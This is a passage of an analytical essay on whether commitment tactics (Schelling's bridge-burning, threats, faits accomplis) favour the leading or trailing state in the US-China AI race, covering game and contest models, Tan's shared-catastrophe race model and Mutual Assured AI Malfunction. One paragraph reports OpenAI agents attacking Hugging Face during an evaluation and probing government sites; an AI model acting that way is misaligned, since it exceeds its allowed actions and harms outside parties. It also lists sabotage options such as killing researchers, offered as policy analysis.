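# Do Commitment Tactics Favor the Leading or the Trailing AI Power?

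## What commitment tactics are, and who leads and trails in AI

A commitment tactic is a visible step that removes or penalizes one's own options in order to change what a rival does. The standard example is a general who burns the bridge behind his army. The enemy can see that his soldiers can no longer retreat, and may decide that the ground isn't worth fighting for. Economists and strategists worked out the logic in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly in work on wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence.

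The same logic applies to states competing over advanced AI. The leader is the state ahead at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given time, and the laggard is the state behind. The United States currently leads and China trails, but these roles could change. The leader can push development or deployment so far that undoing it becomes very hard. The laggard can threaten to sabotage the leader's projects and try to show that it would accept the resulting escalation, which is the core of the 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

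### Gaining by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea of commitment tactics its standard form. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled hitting on it in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding text of game theory.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) illustrates commitment with a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller knows it, so the seller has no reason to believe him if he says he will stop at $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. His refusal to go higher is now credible, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet helps the buyer only because it makes every price above $16,000 worse for him.

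Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguished several moves of this sort, of which three matter most here:

- An unconditional commitment fixes what one will do, whatever the rival does. It amounts to taking the first move in a game where moving first is an advantage.
- A threat fixes a response. If the rival does one thing, the threatener will do another, and the other is something the threatener would plainly prefer not to do when the time came.
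- A promise is a commitment that the rival welcomes. Schelling suggested, with a "perhaps", that its real mark is the rival's power to enforce it or to release the promiser from it.

Thomas Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. Someone who says he will call the police on a trespasser is usually giving a warning, which needs no commitment because he would want to call them anyway. Similarly, an AI laggard that would rather fight than live under the leader's dominance only has to make its preferences known, while one that would rather back down needs some way to commit itself to fighting.

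Threats and promises also tend to come together. Schelling observed that a government can't get spies to come forward just by threatening relentless pursuit. It also has to promise immunity to those who do, since otherwise they gain nothing by it.

Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, and the political scientist Slantchev (2014) agrees in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. The target considers whether the threat will be carried out and whether complying is better than suffering it. The threatener's own losses don't affect the second question, so a driver can succeed in threatening to smash an old car with a new one if the other driver believes him. Schelling did allow one exception, for cases where the rival might misread the situation and ignore the threat. The threatener then has to weigh the harm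 it would suffer by carrying out the threat, and the side with less to lose may be the only one willing to make it.

### The game of Chicken in numbers

Chicken is a game in which each side wants the other to yield and both do worst if neither yields. The name comes from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoffs below are from Slantchev's notes, with side A's payoff first in each cell.

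| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds firm** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Suppose first that both sides choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, so neither can safely count on the other to yield. Let q be the probability that B holds firm. A's expected payoff is −q if it yields and (1 − q) − 5q, or 1 − 6q, if it holds firm. A has no reason to prefer either choice when these are equal, which happens when q is 0.2. The same calculation applies to B. So each side holds firm 20 percent of the time, both hold firm and collide 4 percent of the time, and each side's expected payoff is −0.2.

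This is one of three equilibria (patterns in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice). In the other two, one side always holds firm and the other always yields, but the table doesn't show which side will yield. Slantchev therefore treats the 20 percent mixture as the reasonable prediction for a real crisis.

Suppose A burns its bridge, removing its own option to yield, and B sees this before choosing. B then gets −1 if it yields and −5 if it holds firm, so it yields. A gets 1, up from an expected −0.2, and B gets −1. In this model, the chance of a collision falls from 4 percent to zero, but only if B has seen the bridge burn and has not burned its own.

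Schelling described commitment as attaching a penalty to every course except the chosen one, and the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose A will suffer a public humiliation worth 3 points if it yields. Against a firm B, A now loses 4 points in total by yielding and 5 by colliding, so A would still yield, and B can work that out. A's firmness is believable only if the penalty is above 4 points, and a smaller penalty harms A with no benefit.

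The payoffs are symmetric. If B burns its bridge first, B gets 1 and A gets −1. The side that binds itself first wins, regardless of strength. Schelling made the general point in 1956, when he objected to the phrase "bargaining power", arguing that money, military strength and the ability to withstand losses are not always advantages in a bargain and sometimes do harm.

### What a commitment needs in order to work

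A commitment works only if the rival sees and understands it. Slantchev's example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would have deterred an American attack if the Soviets had told anyone about it. This requirement also gives the target a defense, because threats can't influence someone who can't receive them. Schelling noted that a party who cuts off communication early enough may deter the other side from making the threat at all. By the same reasoning, an AI project puts no pressure on a rival that doesn't know about it.

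A commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Schelling himself pointed out that the house buyer's bet is not, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party will accept, since he collects nothing unless the house sells for more than $16,000. A commitment that somebody can buy back only changes who takes part in the bargaining.

Timing also matters. Schelling imagined two parties bargaining by letter, where a signature binds the signer but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both could sign before either letter is delivered, which would bind them to incompatible positions and make a deal impossible. This is the outcome that gives each side −5 in the Chicken table. Schelling thought the best defense against a threat was to carry out the act before the other side made the threat, since there would then be nothing left to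 deter. If that isn't possible, a party can speed up a first stage that visibly commits it to finishing.

States have no standard way of committing themselves. Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" binds the speaker absolutely, and whoever says it first wins. In real societies, he wrote, the topic comes down to "who can commit, how, and with what assurance of appreciation by the other side." He added that the means are rarely equal. A democratic government can bind itself through public opinion or a legislature that won't reconvene in time, which a totalitarian government may not be able to do. Delegation can also fail, because a leader used to one-man rule, Slantchev warns, may not believe that Congress constrains a president.

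### Why it is easier to stop a rival from starting

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a rival from starting something. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make a rival stop or reverse what it is already doing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gave several reasons to expect compellence to be harder than deterrence.

Initiative is the first of them. A driver who parks across a road only has to sit there, and the approaching driver must decide whether to collide. To make the parked car move, the approaching driver has to build up so much speed that he can't stop, early enough for the parked driver to get out of the way.

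The pressure also has to continue until the rival acts, so the side applying it must be able to bear it for that long. A tripwire can threaten destruction out of all proportion to what it guards, because if it works, the threat is never carried out. Threatening to set off a large bomb unless a rival moves is much less convincing.

A compellent threat also needs a deadline that gives the rival enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the threat. Slantchev cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he was ready to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev considers this bad strategy because the Soviets could have used the wait to make their missiles operational.

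Finally, "go back" is a less clear demand than "stop where you are" because it leaves open how far. The rival also has to believe that the demands will end once it complies. A deterring side proves its good faith every day that it doesn't shoot, but a compelling side can't prove its good faith in advance, and a target that expects a second demand has less reason to meet the first. Slantchev concludes that deterrence works best with threats and compellence with promises, partly because a reward gives the rival a reason to provide evidence that it has complied.

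Deterrence and compellence are harder to tell apart when the target is already doing what the demand is meant to stop. Schelling cited a finer scheme by the political scientist J. David Singer, which classifies cases by whether the target is acting now and whether it would go on acting if left alone. The leading AI power is already developing frontier systems and would continue if left alone. A demand that it halt its training runs is therefore compellence, which raises the problems of setting a deadline and defining how much must stop. A demand that it never deploy a system above some stated level looks like deterrence, since nobody has crossed that threshold yet. But the leader gets a little closer to the threshold every month, and no single step need look like a crossing.

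Schelling called this kind of advance "salami tactics" and credited children with inventing it. Told not to go in the water, a child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. In 1956 Schelling had proposed dividing the threat into small steps as well. To protect a dog from being kicked, for example, someone could threaten a small punishment for each step toward the dog, even though the steps do no harm. Schelling was not writing about AI, but by inference his approach would mean modest penalties for large chip purchases or new data centers, long before any dangerous system exists. Such penalties are easier to believe than one enormous threat, but the laggard would have to start imposing them while the leader's conduct still looked ordinary.

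### Who leads, and in what

Most estimates put China's best AI models several months behind those of the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a lag of about six to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, got the same range when it compared GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news report from November 2026, cites that comparison and a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) trailed the frontier by three to six months. The report suggests the gap could widen to nine months.

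The lag between open and closed models is only a proxy for the lag between countries. It is useful because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, but it excludes closed Chinese models and systems that American companies have not released.

The gap in benchmark scores is much less settled. On October 5, 2026, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a broad test of question-answering and reasoning, down from about 9 percent in May. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported scores of 81.1 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. About seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's newest model scored 65 on another broad index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and that the best Chinese model scored 47, about 28 percent lower.

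Little of that difference can be a real change in the gap between the two countries. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had revised its index to include tests on which Chinese models did worse. When scores are close to a test's maximum, a small difference in points can also hide a large difference in ability. The 3 percent figure describes one strong model, and only three of the top fifteen on LiveBench were Chinese. The lag in months is probably a better guide, though it also depends on which models one compares.

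A model's performance on a single skill can differ from its average. Tom's Hardware reports that recent Chinese models fall short in cybersecurity. Because the contest may depend on hacking a rival's data centers, that gap could matter more than any general index, but model benchmarks don't measure the human hackers and intelligence services that a state can also use.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and has tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rent capacity to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it lacks chips, while DeepSeek is moving to processors from the Chinese company Huawei. An advantage in chips produces a less than proportional advantage in capability because, as ChinaTalk explains, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the step before.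 If the multiple were four, for example, a country with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be one step behind, and a country with a sixteenth would be two steps behind. Chip counts also leave out how efficiently engineers use the chips.

The laggard also borrows from the leader. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind others. It includes distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), copying proven methods, and stealing secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be about 13 to 14 months behind, roughly twice the present lag.

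The country with the most capable AI models may not be the one whose models are used most. A cheap model that is half a year old may spread through an economy faster than an expensive new one, and The Business Times reports that low-cost Chinese models are closing the gap with American ones in user numbers. The newspaper also reports that the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030, so the country with more users may not be the one with more revenue. Military use depends on what armed forces buy, trust and train with, which public benchmarks don't measure.

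Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, thinks that Americans mix these leads together too readily. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. She argues that many of the areas in which China seems to be winning are not critical to frontier progress, and that some claims of a Chinese lead mistake ambitions for achievements. This is a fair objection to muddled measures of the frontier, but it settles less about commitment tactics, which act on a rival's beliefs and fears. A state that fears a rival's army will respond to the military lead it perceives, regardless of how the two countries' AI models rank.

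The table below applies Schelling's three moves to the two roles. The entries are inferences from his definitions. Some moves are harder to use than others, and a promise of restraint is especially hard to make believable when each side can cheat undetected.

| Move | Open to the leader | Open to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitment | Deploy AI so widely that withdrawing it would be ruinous | Lock in a catch-up program that no later government can cheaply cancel |
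| Threat | Bind itself to retaliate for any sabotage | Bind itself to sabotage projects that cross a stated line |
| Promise | Accept inspected limits, or guarantee the laggard a share of the gains | Give up sabotage and accept inspected limits if the leader does the same |

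## The case that commitment favors the leader

A fait accompli is a completed change that leaves the rival to choose between accepting it and escalating. Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 is a standard example. President Nasser took the canal without making threats or moving in small steps, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs. Britain and France then had to accept this or use force.

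Advanced AI may give the leader the same kind of advantage. Each time the leader builds or deploys a new system, it changes the situation the laggard faces, without having to demand anything. The laggard then has to decide whether undoing the change is worth a fight.

### Who has to start the fight

*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without setting off a major war, argues that a rival that can undo the change only by fighting knows that fighting would be worse for it than acquiescing, and that it would be the one starting the war. The study quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that the "former defender is now the potential challenger". In Schelling's terms, the rival has missed its chance to deter and now has to compel, which is harder.

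Disputes over territory provide some evidence. In a 2017 study cited by War on the Rocks, the political scientist Dan Altman found that states had more success gaining territory by military fait accompli than by coercion. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, qualifies this finding. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, where he was once a fellow, large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have persisted. States that want territory now tend to grab a small area and then try to avoid a war over it.

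The comparison with AI is loose. A state that trains a model in its own data centers takes nothing from anyone, so a laggard that attacked those data centers would look even more like the aggressor than a state trying to win back a lost province. Small seizures, however, succeed because the victim can tolerate the loss. A laggard can probably tolerate any single new model, but it may not tolerate the step that would give the leader lasting dominance. This suggests that the fait accompli protects the leader best in the early and middle stages of the race, when the least is at stake.

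A laggard might prefer to strike a bargain before any of this happens. War on the Rocks reports that another political scientist, Ahmer Tarar, traces the military fait accompli to a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it. In the AI version, the leader would offer to slow down in return for concessions, and the laggard would refuse because the leader could speed up again as soon as it had them.

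Mazarr, a critic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, that if one side reaches superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at many tasks) before its rival attacks, it will be able to prevent the attack. He and two colleagues had made the same point earlier. Mazarr calls this ability a "veto power" over the rival's strategy. A threat to sabotage the leader's projects would therefore work only until the leader reached superintelligence.

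This is the strongest argument for the leader, but it depends on the veto beginning at a definite moment, which Mazarr doubts. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its advantages taking years to produce tangible results. If he is right, a leader might become very good at stopping cyberattacks while remaining exposed to missiles or to spies inside its laboratories. Mazarr wants both sides to promise not to attack, and he criticizes the threat of sabotage mainly because it could start a war by mistake. He doesn't conclude that the leader would win a contest of commitments.

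### Discouraging the rival from competing

A leader could also commit to so much effort that the laggard competes less hard. Economists study this with contest models, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize and more effort raises the chance of winning. Lobbying and patent races are the usual examples.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favorite who can commit first chooses more effort than when both players choose at the same time, while an underdog who can commit first chooses less. Baik and Shogren (2008), in a comment on Dixit's article with the same title, first published in 1992, define the favorite as the player whose chance of winning is above one-half when both move at once.

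Suppose, for example, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, each unit of effort costs 1, and winning is worth 3 to the leader and 2 to the laggard. The leader is the favorite because it has more to gain. A lead in AI is more like a lower cost of effort, but the mathematics is the same. If winning were worth 2 to both sides and effort cost the leader a third less per unit, each side would choose the same effort as before.

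Let x be the leader's effort and y the laggard's. The laggard's payoff is 2y/(x + y) − y, so for a given x it does best when it chooses y so that x + y = √(2x). If the leader moves first, it can anticipate this reply, and its own payoff is 3x/√(2x) − x, which is highest when x is 1.125. The same method gives the results when the laggard moves first.

| Who commits first | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
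|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (both move at once) | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| Leader | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 75% | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Laggard | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 67% | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The leader does better by committing first than by moving at the same time as the laggard. The laggard sees the leader's larger effort and cuts its own, which raises the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 75 percent. But the cost of the extra effort offsets most of that gain, so the leader's payoff rises by only about 4 percent, while the laggard's falls by more than half.

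The leader does better still if the laggard commits first. The laggard then chooses a modest effort, and the leader eases off in response. Much less effort is wasted, and both end up better off than if they had moved at the same time.

Baik and Shogren asked what happens when the players also choose the order of moves, and Wolfgang Leininger studied the same question independently in 1993. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, summarize their common answer as the underdog always moving first. The table shows why. Suppose each side decides whether to move early or late, and they move at the same time if they make the same choice. If the leader goes early, the laggard gets 0.32 by going early too and 0.125 by going late. If the leader goes late, the laggard gets 0.33 by going early and 0.32 by going late. The laggard should therefore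 go early in either case. The leader can work this out, so it waits, because it gets 1.33 by going late and 1.08 by going early.

In this model, a leader that would otherwise have to move at the same time as the laggard gains by committing first, but it gains more by waiting for the laggard to move. This complicates the claim that commitment favors the leader. The best choice also depends on what the leader wants. If it cares only about the gap between its own payoff and the laggard's, it should be indifferent, because the gap is exactly 1 whichever side goes first. If it cares only about winning, it should commit first, which gives it a 75 percent chance of winning. States that regard second place in AI as ruinous may well have this preference.

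The better outcome also requires the laggard to stick to its modest effort. In the model each side moves only once, so the laggard can't change its effort later. A real laggard could wait for the leader to ease off and then spend more. In the example it would want to raise its effort from 0.33 to about 0.49, and the leader would end up with about 1.07, slightly less than if both had moved at once. A leader that expects this has no reason to wait.

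Experiments give the theory partial support. In *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) found that favorites who moved first committed more effort than the simultaneous game predicts, and that underdogs often chose their best reply. Total spending was also significantly higher than that game predicts. This matches the second row of the table, which has the highest total spending of the three.

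Commitment in a contest also depends on what the other side can observe. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, assumed that the second mover must pay a small fee to see how much effort the first has made. Commitment then loses all its value, however small the fee. The second mover can work out what the first will do, so it has no reason to pay. Because the second mover doesn't look, the first can't influence it by spending more, and both spend what they would have spent if they had moved simultaneously. In the example, the leader would be back at 1.08 and the laggard at 0.32.

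The result changes if the second mover can see what the first mover's effort achieved. A long jumper can see how far the previous jumper went, which is worth knowing even if everyone's training is predictable, because luck also affects the distance. Morgan and Várdy find that commitment then keeps its full value, provided that looking is easy enough. This suggests that a leader that wants to discourage a laggard should show it working systems, because announcements of spending may have no effect.

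These models leave out sabotage, so the laggard can compete less hard but can't destroy what the leader has built. They also leave out shared catastrophe, so the burden of extra effort falls only on the side that makes it. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi relax the second assumption by letting each side's effort shrink the prize. The order of moves then no longer depends on who is more likely to win. The favorite may commit first, and in some cases both sides move at once. Their paper isn't about AI, but an AI race would shrink the prize in much the same way if disaster became more likely as both sides sped up.

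### Racing when a catastrophe would hit both sides

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) includes the catastrophe directly in its model. David Tan, a finance scholar, released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The model has two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed. He calls whichever state deploys first the "Leader", although the two start out identical.

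The model uses five quantities. V is the value of a successful AGI and I is the cost of deploying it. The probability that the system is safe is π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, though by less and less. If the system is unsafe, each state suffers a loss of D. S is the share of the value that goes to the state that didn't deploy, and Tan expects it to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

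- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other state: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares deploying first with coming second. With S at zero, the state prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 8, D is 100 and S is zero. A state prefers going first to coming second once V is above 10. But its expected payoff from deploying is positive only when V is above 35, because the gains must also outweigh an expected loss of 20 from catastrophe. If V is 20, the state that deploys expects −12 and the other expects −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, yet each would rather go first than second. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the lower threshold stays at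 10 and the upper one rises to 60, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

Tan contrasts his AGI race with nuclear deterrence. Under deterrence, a state that holds its fire survives as long as the other side also holds fire, so the payoff from holding fire is about zero. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting does not make a state safe, because it is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

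That conclusion assumes that if this state doesn't deploy, its rival will immediately deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Both payoffs contain the same π because Tan compares the two positions at a single moment, when one of the states deploys. If the rival couldn't deploy yet, waiting would make deployment much safer. Under Tan's formula for safety research, doubling the research time would raise π from 0.8 to 0.96. At a V of 20, the expected payoff from deploying would rise from −12 to about 7.

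The rival might also be able to deploy but choose not to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds the system. When the chance of catastrophe is low, each side prefers to build regardless of what the other does. When it is high enough, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so a mutual pause becomes stable. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. How bad losing the race would be doesn't affect this threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't racing, but it does affect how sure each side must be that the other will hold back.

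Tan anticipates part of this objection. He discusses a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighed the advantage of going first. Tan answers that their model describes the time before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. So the crux is whether the rival would deploy if this state held back, an empirical question that can't be settled with algebra.

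Tan also accepts that a verified lead changes the result. If monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the state ahead can ignore the pressure to go first and deploy only when the expected payoff is positive. This matters for the present race, in which one side is ahead, because the model gives the most urgent reasons for haste to two states that are level. A state with a clear and visible lead can slow down, at least until the laggard gets close. Tan warns that near the end, a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

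Beliefs about safety can add to the pressure. In the example above, suppose a state thinks its own system would be safe with a probability of 0.8 and its rival's with a probability of only 0.7. Going first would reduce its expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which is more than the deployment cost of 8. It would rather deploy first than let the rival do so, even if the system were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". Either side can believe its own system is safer, so the premium doesn't favor the leader in particular, but a leader that sincerely held this belief would be hard to stop with threats.

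### Speed and the period of ambiguity

A leader that pushes ahead might also claim to be making the world safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for faster development in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in a long period when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. They assume the worst, build up in response and may decide it is safer to strike early. Her historical parallel is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period before AGI, and AGI itself might then help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

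Kreps assumes enough transparency for governments to follow each other's progress, for example through published evaluations or estimates of computing power. A secret sprint would therefore lose most of the benefit she describes. She admits that a state which opens up while its rival doesn't could put itself at a disadvantage. A leader that fears sabotage also has reasons to hide its progress.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who studies AI policy, argues that speed itself is the danger because it leads competitors to cut corners on safety and security. He also expects much faster progress than Kreps, who puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short whatever the leader does, and going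 faster will gain the leader much less.

Kreps's argument is about stability, and she doesn't claim that racing gives the leader more bargaining power. At most, her argument gives the leader a justification for racing. A laggard that believed the argument might have less reason to resist, but one that expects the leader to dominate it would find little comfort in learning sooner exactly how far behind it was.

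### What the leader can and can't undo

Most of the case for the leader assumes that AI progress is hard to reverse, which is true of only some kinds of progress. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Brundage mentions that OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. Withdrawing a model may be disruptive if millions of people have come to depend on it, but the company can still do it in an afternoon.

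Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. A leader could use such a release as a binding commitment, but it would also give the laggard its model. The laggard has less to lose by publishing weights. This suggests that the least reversible kind of release suits the side that is behind, at least if that side wants to spread its models rather than keep a secret advantage.

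Knowledge is also permanent, since researchers can't unlearn a method that works, but methods tend to reach the laggard too. Data centers are partly reversible, since their owners can leave them idle but can't recover most of the money. In Tan's model, this would make deployment more likely. If a state had already paid 6 of the 8 units that deployment costs, it would prefer to go first once V was above 2.5 instead of 10. Large early investments might therefore work as a weak commitment, because they make stopping wasteful but not impossible.

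In 2026 OpenAI, a leading company, paused training twice and then dropped a planned release. In August it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it announced a broader pause after further incidents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

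These pauses weaken any claim that a leader can't stop. An American negotiator who said the race had its own momentum would have to explain why OpenAI had just slowed down. The pauses are also some evidence, though not strong, against Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster that alarms everyone, would do little to slow the race. OpenAI is only one company, and its American competitors were free to continue. The August pause lasted two weeks, less than a tenth of the estimated American lead. OpenAI was also reacting to its own safety failures, so the pauses don't show whether the United States would stop in response to a Chinese threat.

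Reversals by leading companies weaken the argument that unconditional commitments favor the leader more than the argument that faits accomplis do. A rival that has watched a leading company turn back will be less inclined to believe that an unconditional commitment is irreversible, but a fait accompli doesn't need to be irreversible. Nasser could have returned the Suez Canal at any time, but his seizure was still a fait accompli because he didn't want to return it and Britain and France would have to fight to make him. Similarly, a leader that could stop but prefers to continue still leaves the laggard to decide whether to escalate.

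## The case that commitment favors the laggard

A fait accompli works only if the rival would rather live with it than fight. The case for the laggard is that no state would willingly live under a rival's superintelligence. A laggard that expects to be subjugated has little more to lose by escalating, while the leader has a comfortable position to protect. Wrecking an AI project may also cost far less than building one. If both points hold, a state that can't win the race could still deter the leader from finishing it.

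### The cost of wrecking a data center

In March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones attacked American data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*. Water used to fight the fires did more damage. More than six months later, Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

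These were ordinary cloud-computing sites. AI data centers tend to be much larger and so easier to hit, and each gigawatt of AI capacity costs an estimated $50 billion or more. The strikes may also have changed building plans. Emirati officials have raised the idea of putting data centers underground, and OpenAI still hasn't signed a lease for its share of a planned 5-gigawatt complex there, though the newspaper doesn't attribute this to the drones.

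This is good evidence about costs but weak evidence about threats. Iran was already under attack and hitting back, so it didn't have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth starting a war. Its targets were also within 200 miles of its territory, and a state trying to reach data centers in Texas would not be that close.

The most advanced American projects may be exposed in other ways. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier data centers are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centers, laboratories, and chip supply would take time and effort that the leader would otherwise spend on staying ahead. If they are right, the threat of sabotage alone slows the leader.

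### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

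MAIM rests on several premises. A state with sole access to superintelligence might invent new weapons so quickly that it could disarm even a nuclear rival. Other states couldn't trust its assurances that it would use this power peacefully. They would also fear that it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. And since AI projects are vulnerable, states that felt threatened would attack them before they produced superintelligence.

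On this view, the most dangerous moment is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if research suddenly ran at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. Assuming that the United States leads, he gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. By these estimates, which are one analyst's judgment, each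 claim is more likely than not, but the chance that all three hold is only about 25 percent.

The proposal's ladder of escalation starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers and then wider hostilities. Delaney's own list, which is partly his invention, is more detailed and includes hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, killing leading researchers, and setting off a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the later steps than the earlier ones.

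Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM both as a description of the current situation, which they call the default, and as a policy to adopt. Critics complained that the paper blurred the two. Hendrycks and Khoja have since explained that the default is unplanned preemption, where frightened states attack whenever they think they must. They want governments to make the default more stable by agreeing on escalation ladders, clarifying red lines, allowing inspections, and not protecting their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a sprint.

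If the description is correct, a laggard already has leverage and can use it without anyone's permission. The recommended policy would give it more, but the leader would have to agree to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of the ways governments might handle advanced AI, also says that a standoff of this kind may be the default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects well enough and was able to sabotage them.

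MAIM is mutual in principle, since the leader could also sabotage the laggard's projects. But the threat restrains whichever state is closest to superintelligence, so it restrains the leader more. This implies that MAIM favors the laggard, although *Superintelligence Strategy* presents it as an argument for stability.

### How much risk each side will accept

The laggard's threat is more convincing if the laggard would accept a greater risk of war than the leader would. Critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which a side still prefers holding firm to yielding, measures this willingness.

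Suppose a side that holds firm faces a probability p of disaster and otherwise wins. Its expected payoff is (1 − p) × win + p × disaster. Holding firm is better than yielding as long as this is greater than the payoff from yielding, which is true when p is below:

(win − yield) / (win − disaster)

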